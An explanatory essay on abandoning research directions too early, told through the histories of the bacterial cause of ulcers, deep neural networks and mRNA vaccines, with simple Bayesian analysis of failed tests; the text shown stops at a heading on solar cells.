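# Abandoning research directions too early: when small, cheap tests reject ideas that need long investment

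## What it means to abandon a research direction too early

Abandoning a research direction too early means giving up on a line of work that was still worth pursuing, usually because a small or short test went badly. Most ideas fail, and nobody has the resources to develop them all to the end, so scientists, companies and funders routinely run a pilot study or build a rough prototype and drop whatever shows no promise. But some ideas work only at large scale or after years of development, and these can fail a small early test even though they are sound.

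A much-discussed case is the search for the cause of peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the stretch of gut just below it. For most of the twentieth century doctors blamed them mainly on acid, though a few researchers suspected bacteria. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no spiral bacteria in more than a thousand samples of stomach lining that Palmer had collected with a suction tube. Palmer concluded that the organisms earlier researchers had described came from the mouth and multiplied only after death or close to an ulcer. Sources differ on the exact count. Warren and Marshall (1983), in *Unidentified curved bacilli on gastric epithelium in active chronic gastritis*, give 1,140 biopsies; Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, give 1,180 subjects; and Shaw, in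 *False Epistemologies*, gives a thousand patients plus 180 extra biopsies from the same people.

Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, began seeing curved bacteria in stomach biopsies in 1979, and Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, joined him in 1981. They found the bacteria in 58 of 100 consecutive gastroscopy patients (Marshall and Warren, 1984, *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis*). All 13 patients with a duodenal ulcer carried them, as did 18 of the 22 with a gastric ulcer (Marshall, 2001, *Helicobacter pylori*). Later trials confirmed that clearing the infection cured the ulcers, and the two shared a Nobel Prize in 2005. Marshall estimates that more than half the population carried the bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, when Palmer looked for it, which would mean that Palmer missed it several hundred times in a row.

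### Why Palmer found nothing

The usual explanation is that Palmer used the wrong stain for finding this bacterium. Pathologists dye a slice of tissue before examining it under a microscope, and different dyes bring out different things. Palmer used haematoxylin and eosin. *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* (Šešelja and Straßer) describes this stain as excellent for showing the structure of tissue, but it shows the bacterium poorly. In *Helicobacter*, the Nobel lecture, Warren (2005) recalls that the first case appeared as a thin blue line on the surface of an ordinary stained section. Warren thought the line looked like bacteria at high magnification, but colleagues could not see them. Warren then applied a silver stain to the same biopsy, and the bacteria stood out even at low magnification.

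The lack of a silver stain may not fully explain why Palmer missed the bacteria. He took samples blind, with a suction tube. Researchers at the time assumed that any bacteria in the human stomach would live in the acid-producing upper part, as they did in animals, but Warren and Marshall found theirs mostly in the antrum, near the exit. Shaw suggests that the suction was too weak to lift the organisms off the stomach wall. The 1983 letters state flatly that Palmer did not use silver, but in 2001 Marshall called the missing stain a guess.

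Fourteen years earlier, however, Freedberg and Barron (1940) had reported in *The presence of spirochetes in human gastric mucosa* that a silver method would show spiral bacteria in human stomach tissue. They found the organisms in 13 of 35 surgical patients. They wrote that the ordinary stain gave similar results, only less clearly, but Barron gave a stronger warning in the discussion after the talk, saying that they had needed silver to make the organisms out. Palmer cited this paper, as Radomski and colleagues point out.

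Most researchers had abandoned the idea that bacteria cause peptic ulcers before Palmer's study, although many accounts say his one bad test ended a thriving field. Radomski and colleagues searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcer from 1943 to 1953, the decade before the study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a word that includes it. Researchers had abandoned the idea for several reasons. Early bacteriologists had backed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their results. Surgeons had learned to cut the vagus nerve, which reduces acid, and the operation worked fairly well. Stress had become a popular explanation, especially during the war. Palmer's result probably helped to keep researchers from returning to the idea.

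The philosopher Kevin Zollman has argued that gastroenterologists acted properly in staying away, because a large study had found nothing and they could hardly be blamed for believing it. Šešelja and Straßer argue instead that the study carried more weight than its methods deserved, and that the bacterial hypothesis still offered enough open lines of work in the 1950s to be worth pursuing. Barron's remark makes theirs the stronger argument, at least for anyone who had read the 1940 discussion. The dispute also shows that "too early" is useful only if it means that, on the evidence people had or could easily have got, the chance of success still justified the investment needed to continue. Hindsight can't settle this, because it may be reasonable to drop an idea that later turns out to be right, or to spend another five years on one that never works.

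### Noise errors and threshold errors

A *research direction* is a line of work that people pursue through many projects, as opposed to a single experiment or paper. "Bacteria cause ulcers" was a direction, and Palmer's biopsies were one project within it. A *probe* is a small, cheap test used to decide whether a direction deserves more investment. A *false negative* is a negative probe result for an idea that would work with proper development. A *false positive* is a good result for an idea that does not work, or whose benefit disappears at full scale. The ulcer story probably includes false positives too. Early in the twentieth century, Edward Rosenow reported producing ulcers with streptococci, but later researchers using his technique could not reproduce the result, which hurt the bacterial direction.

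The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when that effect exists. It equals one minus the false-negative rate, so a test with 80% power misses a real effect of that size one time in five. A *stopping rule* is the condition under which people drop a direction. Funders sometimes write it down in advance, but more often the rule is unwritten and is something like "when the grant runs out" or "when the students lose interest".

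False negatives come in two kinds. One kind, the *noise error*, comes from too few observations, and making more observations reliably fixes it. Freedberg and Barron had 54 usable slides from patients with duodenal ulcer and chronic gastritis, and only two showed any bacteria. Anyone who looked at a single slide would almost certainly have seen none. If each slide independently had the same chance of showing bacteria, examining about 60 slides would give a 90% chance of seeing them at least once.

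A *threshold error* comes from testing an idea with less scale, time or quality than it needs to work. Warren and Marshall nearly made one in 1982, when they were trying to grow the bacteria from their patients' stomach biopsies. The laboratory's technicians were throwing out negative plates after 48 hours, as they did with routine samples. That rule makes sense for throat swabs, because other microbes soon overrun the plate, but the stomach bacterium takes three or four days to become visible. Samples from the first 34 patients produced no culture. The bacterium grew from the 35th patient's sample because that plate happened to be left in the incubator over the Easter weekend. Testing more patients on the 48-hour schedule would not have helped.

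Suppose a test misses a real effect with probability β, and people repeat it n times independently. The chance that every repeat misses is βⁿ. If β is one half, five repeats bring the chance of missing the effect down to about 3%. But if the effect appears only above some threshold of investment, β is 1 for any test below that threshold, and repeating the test doesn't make finding the effect more likely.

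The same calculation applies to Palmer's study. If 500 of the samples came from infected people, and the method could detect the bacteria in just one in a hundred of those, the chance of missing all 500 would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation, and the method as Palmer used it must have had almost no power to detect the bacteria. The study's large size made it convincing but did not make up for this weakness.

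Repeating tests can make matters worse by increasing confidence in a wrong answer. Someone who gives an idea a 20% chance and believes that each test has 50% power should put the chance below 1% after five negative results. But if all five tests were below the threshold, they carried no information, and the right figure is still 20%.

### How much silence should count

Many directions never get a clean test. They simply go on for years without a success, and somebody has to decide what the silence means. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer once two numbers are on the table: the chance p that the direction works at all, and the average time T that a working direction would take to produce its first success. If success arrives at a constant rate, a direction that works has a probability of e^(−t/T) of still having produced nothing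 after t years. The chance that it works, given t years of silence, is then

P = p · e^(−t/T) / (p · e^(−t/T) + 1 − p)

Ten years without success is much stronger evidence against a direction when the expected wait is short. If the prior chance of success is 20% and the average wait is 15 years, then after ten years without success e^(−10/15) is about 0.51, and the chance falls to 0.103 / 0.903, or about 11%. With an average wait of two years, e^(−10/2) is about 0.007 and the chance falls to roughly 0.2%.

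| Average wait if the direction works | Chance after 5 silent years | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.0% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 5 years | 8.4% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| 15 years | 15% | 11% | 6.2% |

(All rows start from a 20% chance.)

Much of the disagreement over any particular direction is therefore about T, which is hard to know in advance. Suppose people are unsure, and split their 20% evenly between a fast version of the idea, with a two-year wait, and a slow one with a fifteen-year wait. After ten years without success, the total chance is about 6%, and nearly all of it belongs to the slow version. Supporters who say at that point that "it was always going to take longer" are making a legitimate inference, but supporters of a dead idea would say the same thing. By the formula, they must still accept that the chance has fallen from 20% to 6%.

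The constant rate is also an assumption, and often a bad one. Some directions cannot succeed until certain pieces are in place, such as a manufacturing process, a large enough computer or a better microscope. If a direction could not have succeeded in its first eight years, the lack of success in those years is not evidence against it, and only the last two years count. With the fifteen-year wait, the chance after ten years is then 18% instead of 11%. Counting all ten years would repeat the threshold error, spread out over time. Anyone can claim after the fact that the necessary pieces were missing, so the claim deserves more credit when its supporters named the pieces beforehand.

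The decision also depends on how valuable success would be and what else the same people could be doing, so a low probability of success isn't enough to settle it. An 11% chance of success may justify spending a great deal of money if the result would be a cure for a common disease, but probably not if it would be a slightly better antacid.

### Patience, stopping early and breadth

There are three broad views on how to handle research directions that are slow to produce results. Advocates of patience hold that some of the most valuable directions look like failures for a decade or more, as neural networks did to many AI researchers before 2012, so funders should keep supporting some slow directions through years of poor results. Advocates of stopping early hold that most directions that go a long time without results are in fact failing, and that money and talent do more good elsewhere once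 a direction keeps missing its own targets. Advocates of breadth would rather run many cheap attempts in parallel than wait patiently, and would invest further in the ones that work.

In terms of the formula, the first group tends to think that T is long and thresholds are common, while the second tends to think that p was low to begin with. Trying many ideas works only if a small attempt can succeed. If every attempt is below the threshold, a thousand of them will all fail, much as Palmer's thousand biopsies did.

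AI research agents, which are AI systems that propose, run and interpret experiments with little human direction, have made the question more pressing because they make small tests easy to run. A person who spends three months on a pilot study can test only a few ideas a year, and has some reason to think hard about each one. With agents, a laboratory can try hundreds of ideas and repeat every test as often as it likes. That should remove many noise errors, but threshold errors will remain unless somebody also runs the larger or longer test. A direction that fails a hundred quick experiments will also look much more thoroughly refuted than one that failed a single pilot. Agents could instead make long programmes more practical where the obstacle is researchers' time, though they would not have made the bacteria in Perth grow any faster.

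## The case for patience: neural networks before 2012

In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, using a training method that researchers had known since the 1980s. For much of the time in between, many researchers believed, based partly on experiments, that large networks of this kind were too difficult to train. Advocates of patience rely heavily on this case. Their strongest argument is that the experiments were too small. A network with many layers needs a great deal of data and computation before it beats simpler methods, so on this view researchers spent decades repeating the same mistake of testing networks below the scale they needed to succeed. Advocates conclude that a funder who gave up because of those results, even after fifty of them, would have missed the most valuable idea in the field.

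### The perceptron

An artificial neural network is a set of simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, and training means adjusting the weights until the outputs are correct. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, developed an early version called the perceptron in 1957, with a single layer of adjustable weights. An output unit multiplied each of its inputs by a weight, added up the results, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. After a wrong answer, a simple rule adjusted the weights to move the total towards the right answer. Rosenblatt and colleagues showed that if any setting of the weights solves a task, this rule will find one in a finite number of steps.

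The US Office of Naval Research paid for the work and announced it with Rosenblatt at a press conference in 1958. *RcTorch* (2022) quotes a New York Times report that the navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence. Perhaps as many as a hundred groups were soon experimenting with the idea, according to an account reproduced in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022).

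But a single layer fails at some very simple tasks. The standard example is "exclusive or", where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. With both inputs off, the total is zero and the unit must stay off, so θ ≥ 0. With only one input on, it must fire, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, which is wrong. An extra unit between input and output solves the problem if it fires only when both inputs are on and sends the output unit a strong negative signal. Such "hidden" units were hard to train because nobody had a reliable way to work out how much each hidden weight had contributed to an error.

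### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of MIT, went well beyond this example in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They studied machines in which each first-layer unit receives only a small part of the picture. They proved that no such machine can tell whether the number of dark points is odd or even, since at least one unit would need a connection to every point. These machines also cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece, because the units would need more and more connections as the picture grows.

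These theorems concern machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about training several layers, only what they called "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". In the same sentence, they called testing that judgement an important research problem. Many readers remembered only the pessimism. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) repeats the usual story that the book "put an end to perceptrons" and caused a significant fall in funding. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, had already objected in 1970 that Minsky and Papert treated the single layer as the finished structure, when perceptron researchers saw it as a "temporary handhold".

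The dates do not fit the usual story very well. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, and *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) shows that they knew about the limits long before 1969. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins illustrated them with the exclusive-or function. Rosenblatt's 1962 list of fifteen open problems included the lack of an efficient way to train the earlier layers. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training more than one layer, and had largely given up by the mid-1960s. At about the same time, a group at the Stanford Research Institute ran short of money and ideas and turned to building a mobile robot.

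Minsky and Papert defended themselves in 1988 by arguing that perceptron work had already slowed for lack of new results when their book came out, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, recounts. This doesn't quite clear them, because their arguments had been circulating for years before publication. But Widrow's account is hard to reconcile with the claim that the book killed the field, since his group left because it was stuck on a real problem and had something better to do.

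### Backpropagation and the cheque readers

The solution to the training problem became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their work on backpropagation. The method replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight produces a small change in the output. It then uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how each weight affects the error, working back from the output one layer at a time. Finally, it adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process for many examples.

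Others had found the method earlier. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates its invention to 1963 and a reinvention to 1976. If the first date is right, the method existed in some form while Widrow was still looking for it.

Useful products followed fairly soon. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it has far fewer to learn. It read handwritten digits, and its successors read the amounts on bank cheques. Neuron Makers' *Rejection*, a popular history, describes a machine reading thousands of these amounts a day with hardly any errors.

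Networks with many layers should have been the most powerful, but they remained very hard to train. By around 2000, many researchers preferred support vector machines, which separate two categories by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. Training a support vector machine has a single best solution that standard algorithms reliably find, whereas the result of training a neural network depended on its random starting weights and a lot of manual tuning. On the datasets of the time, plain networks usually performed worse than more elaborate methods. In the prologue to a later edition of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues because it used neural networks.

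One funder, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), did stay with the idea. It had supported Hinton since 1987, and in 2004 it approved a programme on neural computation that he led for ten years. Yoshua Bengio and LeCun were early members, and 28 students attended its first summer school in 2005 (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Sandusky's article is CIFAR's own account, and it gives CIFAR considerable credit. The programme cost only about $10 million over ten years. Sutskever, a student in Hinton's laboratory in the early 2000s, told Toronto Life about a group of ten or so people who thought of themselves as outsiders.

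### AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs from the web. Workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk sorted them into about 22,000 categories. ImageNet's annual contest used 1,000 of these categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and its error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

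In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a version of the convolutional network now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports an error rate of 15.3% for their entry and 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on image features designed by hand. AlexNet had eight layers of trained weights and 60 million parameters. Training it took between five and six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to draw video game images.

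Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that, twenty years on, it was clear that the earlier deep networks had failed because they needed far more labelled data and computation. Most earlier collections of labelled images contained tens of thousands of pictures. A network of AlexNet's size would have memorised a set that small and done badly on new images. Even with 1.2 million images this was a serious problem, so the team had to shift, mirror and recolour the pictures to create more variety. They also used a new technique called dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers during each training step.

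The activation function, the curve that turns a unit's total input into its output, also mattered. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of this curve at every layer. The S-shaped logistic curve, a common choice in early networks, has a slope of at most one quarter. Unless large weights compensate, eight layers shrink the signal by a factor of at least 4⁸, or about 65,000, and the early layers hardly learn. AlexNet used the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative totals and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope is one wherever the unit is active. A smaller test network trained several times faster with this function than with an S-shaped curve. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older curves.

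Initialisation, the choice of starting weights, is a related problem. If the weights start too small, signals fade as they pass through the layers. If they start too large, S-shaped units get stuck at the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is close to zero. In 2006 Hinton, Bengio and others got around this with pre-training, in which each layer first learns on its own, without labels, before backpropagation adjusts the whole network. Pre-training did much to revive interest in deep networks, but AlexNet did not use it and started from small random weights. CIFAR's patient funding had supported a technique that the winning network did not need, but it had also helped to keep together the people who built that network.

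### How much did the old method lack besides computing power?

If the early networks had lacked only computing power, running the old method unchanged on a much faster machine should have been enough to make them work. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) came close to testing this two years before AlexNet, in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They trained five networks of different sizes on a graphics card, using ordinary backpropagation and S-shaped units, with no convolution or pre-training. Their benchmark was MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

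| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best published error rates until then were 0.39% and 0.40%, both from more complicated convolutional networks. Cireşan and colleagues called their 0.35% significantly better, but the difference is only four or five test digits out of 10,000, which could easily be luck. It is safer to conclude that the older, simpler method had caught up with the best. Even that was surprising, because only a few years earlier researchers had found deep networks of this type no better than shallow ones.

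The graphics card trained networks about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor of 2010, on which the best network would have needed roughly six months. Processors in the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower still, so training would have taken about ten years. A shorter test would have been misleading. Networks of this size got below 1% error in under two hours on the card, equivalent to about two months on a late-1990s processor. A researcher who stopped there would have had a huge, slow network with an error rate close to 1%, when a much smaller one with a single hidden layer reached 0.70% in 2003. It would have been natural to conclude that the extra layers were a waste of time.

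The experiment benefited from distorted training images as well as speed. Before every pass through the data, the program stretched, rotated and warped each training digit, so the network rarely received the same image twice. Patrice Simard and colleagues had introduced the most important of these distortions in 2003. The distortions reflect human knowledge about handwriting, including that 1s and 7s should be rotated less than other digits because the two look alike. Without the distortions, 12 million weights would probably have been far too many for 60,000 images.

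The starting weights may have helped too. Cireşan and colleagues drew them uniformly from between −0.05 and 0.05. By a rough calculation, this range keeps signals at nearly constant strength in layers of about a thousand units, but would make them fade about fivefold at every layer in a network with 30 units per layer. Using a bigger network therefore removed part of the initialisation problem.

For handwritten digits, computing power was most of what the old method lacked, and warped copies of existing images supplied the extra data. Warping would not have been enough for ImageNet, where a program has to recognise a thousand kinds of object in photographs. That took a huge number of real, labelled pictures, which nobody had in 1990.

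### Sutton's lesson and Hooker's lottery

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019) draws a general rule from stories like this one. He argues that AI researchers usually work as if the computing power available to them were fixed. Under that assumption, the best way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge, and this does help at first. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, computation becomes much cheaper, and the hand-built methods are overtaken by search and learning, two general methods that can use more of it. Massive search beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Search and learning succeeded in the board game Go two decades later, and statistical methods had already won out in speech recognition.

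If Sutton is right, small tests are biased as well as noisy, because they favour the method that is best at today's scale, which may have the least room to grow. This suggests looking at how results change with more computation. A patient funder might ask for evidence like the table above, where the error falls steadily across the first four networks as their size increases.

Sutton's lesson needs some qualification. Convolution builds human knowledge about images into the network, and Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their network needed such assumptions to make up for the data it lacked. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems the lesson applies to, a question Sutton leaves open. Sutton also picked his examples knowing how they had turned out. And the wait can be much longer than a typical project, since the perceptron came 55 years before AlexNet's win.

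Hooker puts more weight on luck. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors were good at running varied instructions one after another, but their limited capacity to move data slowed the large matrix multiplications that neural networks rely on. Engineers had developed graphics chips (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, for games and film, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. Hooker gives the example of a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats. A paper published a year later reported doing the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

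People had deliberately tried to build suitable hardware. Hooker lists several machines from the 1980s and 1990s, many of them better suited to the logic-based AI of the day. The more promising neural designs did not last, because custom chips were expensive to revise and had no consumer market to pay for them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built around transformers, the networks behind today's language models, could similarly hold back alternatives that need different hardware.

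Sutton and Hooker would probably agree about why the early tests failed, but they differ on how well anyone could have predicted what would succeed. If Sutton's bitter lesson is right, researchers can pick out promising directions in advance by asking whether they improve with more computation. On Hooker's account this is harder, because it matters which kind of computation gets cheap, and that may depend on video game sales. Hooker admits that nobody can easily test how an idea would have done on different hardware. As a rough check, a 40-fold speed-up is equivalent to something like fifteen years of progress in ordinary processors, at the pace Cireşan and colleagues describe. So games may have brought the deep-learning boom forward by a decade or more, though it might have happened without them.

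### Were the doubters unreasonable?

Most researchers who left neural networks in the 1960s weren't wrong to leave. Several able groups had tried to train multilayer networks and failed, and Rosenblatt wrote that this was a theoretical problem that bigger machines and simulations alone would not solve. Leaving also led to useful work. Widrow applied the learning rule his group had developed for single-layer networks to antennas and signal filters, and it was later used in modems and in equipment that removes echoes from long-distance calls. Still, nobody had shown that multilayer networks were hopeless, so calling them "sterile" was too strong.

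The later doubters had a weaker case. By 1988 backpropagation had removed the main obstacle of the 1960s, but Minsky and Papert added a chapter to their book predicting that networks trained this way would fail to scale up. Hooker points to a collection of essays from the early 1980s, which Hinton edited with James Anderson, arguing that such networks needed massively parallel hardware. Supporters had thus explained the poor results some twenty years before the hardware arrived. It was sensible to choose a support vector machine for a practical task in 2000, but not to refuse to publish work on neural networks, since one of them held the MNIST record from 2003.

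That record also shows that "abandoned" overstates what happened. The number of researchers did fall, and *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) describes only a handful of dedicated ones from the 1970s to the mid-1980s. But Stephen Grossberg kept publishing on networks in the United States, Kunihiko Fukushima developed an early convolutional design in Japan, and work on statistical learning continued in Soviet and engineering journals. Olazaran argues that the story of a decisive refutation helped the rival camp, which built AI from explicit symbols and rules, by making its approach look like the only one left. The idea survived with few people and fairly little money, which suggests that patient research can be funded cheaply but gives less support to the claim that large sums would have made a difference.

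Marshall Yovits, who funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been "pointless" at the time. Marvin Denicoff, another official there, had heard too many researchers say that one more year and one more million dollars would have been enough. Both were defending their own office's decisions, but the growth in computing power supports their view. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro grew 100- to 1,000-fold per decade. If even the lower rate held back to 1975, the same computation cost about ten million times as much then as in 2010. Matching a €1,000 computer with a graphics card from 2010 would have cost around €10 billion in 1975. A reader's comment on Yuxi Liu's essay *The Perceptron Controversy* makes a similar point about chips, arguing that networks twenty years early would have needed more silicon than anyone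 could afford.

More funding in 1975 could have put more people to work on the training problem. Backpropagation can learn exclusive or on a small computer, so with more people looking, someone might have brought it into general use several years before 1986. Small digit readers might then have come sooner too. The later ingredients came from people who were mostly working on something else, including chip designers, game companies and the millions who put photographs on the web. Marcian Hoff, who developed the single-layer learning rule with Widrow, left for Intel and received much of the credit for inventing the microprocessor. A grant that kept him on neural networks might have slowed their progress by delaying the microprocessor.

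## The case for patience: mRNA medicines and solar cells

Medicines made from messenger RNA (mRNA) and electricity from solar cells both took decades to come into wide use. An immune reaction to mRNA delayed the medicines, and two researchers found a way to avoid it through laboratory experiments on cells. Solar cells worked from the start but were far too expensive. They became affordable only as factories, sales and research budgets grew together over half a century, and no small experiment could have reproduced that growth.

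### A good result that few people followed up

Cells build proteins by reading mRNA, a short-lived working copy of a gene. An mRNA medicine supplies a synthetic copy so that the patient's own cells make a useful protein, such as a missing hormone or a harmless piece of a virus that prepares the immune system for the real virus. Jon Wolff and colleagues tried the simplest version in *Direct gene transfer into mouse muscle in vivo* (1990), injecting mRNA straight into the muscles of mice. They reported that the muscle made the encoded proteins without any special delivery system, in amounts comparable to those from cultured cells under the best conditions.

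The small early test had shown that mRNA could work, but Wolff's team had also injected DNA, which worked about as well. Most of the groups that took up the idea chose DNA, probably because mRNA breaks down so easily, according to *A Comparison of Plasmid DNA and mRNA as Vaccine Technologies*. In August 2021, India became the first country to authorise a DNA vaccine for people, eight months after the first mRNA vaccines were authorised.

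The few researchers who stayed with mRNA had some encouraging results. In 1992 an injection of mRNA for a hormone corrected a disease in rats. *RNA therapy* describes a 1993 experiment in which influenza mRNA, packed in fatty bubbles called liposomes, made mice produce immune cells that attack the virus. In 1995 another group tried an mRNA cancer vaccine in mice.

Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to treat patients with mRNA but could hardly get funding for the research. According to Salon (2021), potential backers rejected one grant application after another because they found the ideas too novel or believed that the body would not let mRNA vaccines work. In 1995, according to Fortune (2023), the university told her to give up the research or accept a demotion and a pay cut, and she took the demotion.

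Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel* reports that Karikó's superiors considered her work unproductive. It was unproductive if measured in grants, but a lack of grants is weak evidence against an idea. The grant reviewers expected mRNA to fail but hadn't tested it, and the university in effect treated their expectation as a test result.

### The immune reaction

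The sceptics were right that the body resists foreign mRNA. Many viruses carry their genes as RNA, so cells have sensors, including the Toll-like receptors, that trigger an immune response when they detect unfamiliar RNA. Synthetic mRNA activated these sensors. The response could cause dangerous inflammation, and it also made cells produce less protein, although the treatment depended on cells making protein from the mRNA. Larger doses made the response stronger.

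Drew Weissman, an immunologist at the same university, began working with Karikó in the late 1990s. *Innovation in the 21st century* traces their solution to transfer RNA, which carries building materials to the cell's protein factories. They found that transfer RNA did not activate the immune system, and it contains many more chemically modified nucleosides (the units that make up RNA) than mRNA does. Karikó and Weissman therefore made mRNA with modified nucleosides, and in 2005 they reported that it provoked a much weaker immune reaction. One successful change replaced uridine, one of the four standard units, with a slightly rearranged form called pseudouridine. In 2008 they showed that pseudouridine also made the mRNA more stable.

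A hundred more experiments with unmodified mRNA would have produced the same immune reaction each time. Progress required a new idea, and testing it took only some dishes of immune cells and a modest supply of RNA. Most of the delay came from the search for that idea, and very few people were looking for it.

Editors at *Nature* rejected the 2005 paper without sending it to reviewers, and a less famous journal published it. *The Critical Contribution of Pseudouridine to mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines* notes that some researchers still thought unmodified mRNA would work better in treatments meant to stimulate the immune system. The German company CureVac used unmodified mRNA in a covid vaccine that was only 48% effective in a 2021 trial. The dose was low and the virus had changed by then, so the use of unmodified mRNA may not fully explain the weak result.

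### Who paid for mRNA

Modified mRNA still had to get into cells before enzymes in the body destroyed it. The vaccines enclose the mRNA in tiny fatty particles called lipid nanoparticles. Some of their lipids are neutral in the blood but become positively charged in the acidic compartment where a cell first holds material it takes in. The charge helps to break open the compartment and release the mRNA. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) reports that Pieter Cullis and colleagues at the University of British Columbia pioneered these particles with significant funding from the Canadian government. The vaccine developers also needed to know which shape of the coronavirus's spike protein to copy. That knowledge grew out of research into a vaccine against a different lung virus; that vaccine had failed in 1966.

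Lalani and colleagues searched public records for US grants and contracts that led directly to the vaccines and found $337 million from before 2020, in 2022 dollars. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, provided $116 million, most of it late in the period. The number of directly related grant-years rose from one between 1985 and 2001 to 21 in 2019. The Department of Defense added $72 million, beginning with a 2011 programme to protect soldiers from infectious diseases, and another agency gave Moderna $148 million for a Zika vaccine in 2016. The total is deliberately cautious and leaves out a further $5.9 billion of indirectly related NIH grants.

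Private investors took over much of the risk after 2005. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* notes that neither BioNTech nor Moderna sold a product in roughly its first ten years. The German investors Thomas and Andreas Strüngmann backed BioNTech from its founding in 2008, and the company lost about €180 million in 2019. According to PharmaVoice, Karikó and Weissman founded a company but could not get the rights to the patent on their discovery from the university, and Karikó moved to BioNTech in 2013.

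These backers had only modest evidence. A trial reported in 2008 found that an mRNA vaccine increased the number of immune cells targeting melanoma patients' tumours. CureVac started a rabies vaccine trial in 2013 and Moderna an influenza one in 2015. Such trials mainly tested safety and immune responses. They couldn't show whether the vaccines prevented illness, but they did show that the idea was still progressing.

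In the large trials of 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech recorded 8 cases of covid among vaccinated volunteers and 162 in a placebo group of about the same size, an efficacy of 95%. Moderna recorded 11 and 185, an efficacy of 94%. The US government went on to spend $29.2 billion on doses, almost 87 times the research spending that Lalani and colleagues could trace from before the pandemic. Karikó and Weissman won the Nobel Prize in 2023.

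The same government then lost patience in August 2025, when the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, more than the whole $337 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines protect poorly against infections such as covid and influenza. Later evidence on influenza doesn't support him. In a trial of more than 40,000 people over 50, Moderna's vaccine was up to 27% more effective than standard shots (Park, *FDA Approves the First mRNA Flu Vaccine*, 2026). The US regulator approved it in August 2026, although approval for people aged 65 and over depends on further data (Shroff, *mFlusiva becomes the first mRNA influenza vaccine approved by the FDA*, 2026).

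Cancer vaccines took longer still. In 2026, 31 years after the experiment in mice, Moderna and Merck announced the first successful late-stage trial of one, in 1,137 melanoma patients, according to Ynetnews' *Moderna, Merck mRNA melanoma vaccine succeeds in first late-stage cancer trial* (2026). All the patients received the standard drug Keytruda, and one group also received a vaccine designed for each patient's tumour. Adding the vaccine cut the risk of recurrence or death by 42%, according to Steinzor's *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (2026).

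### Solar cells find customers

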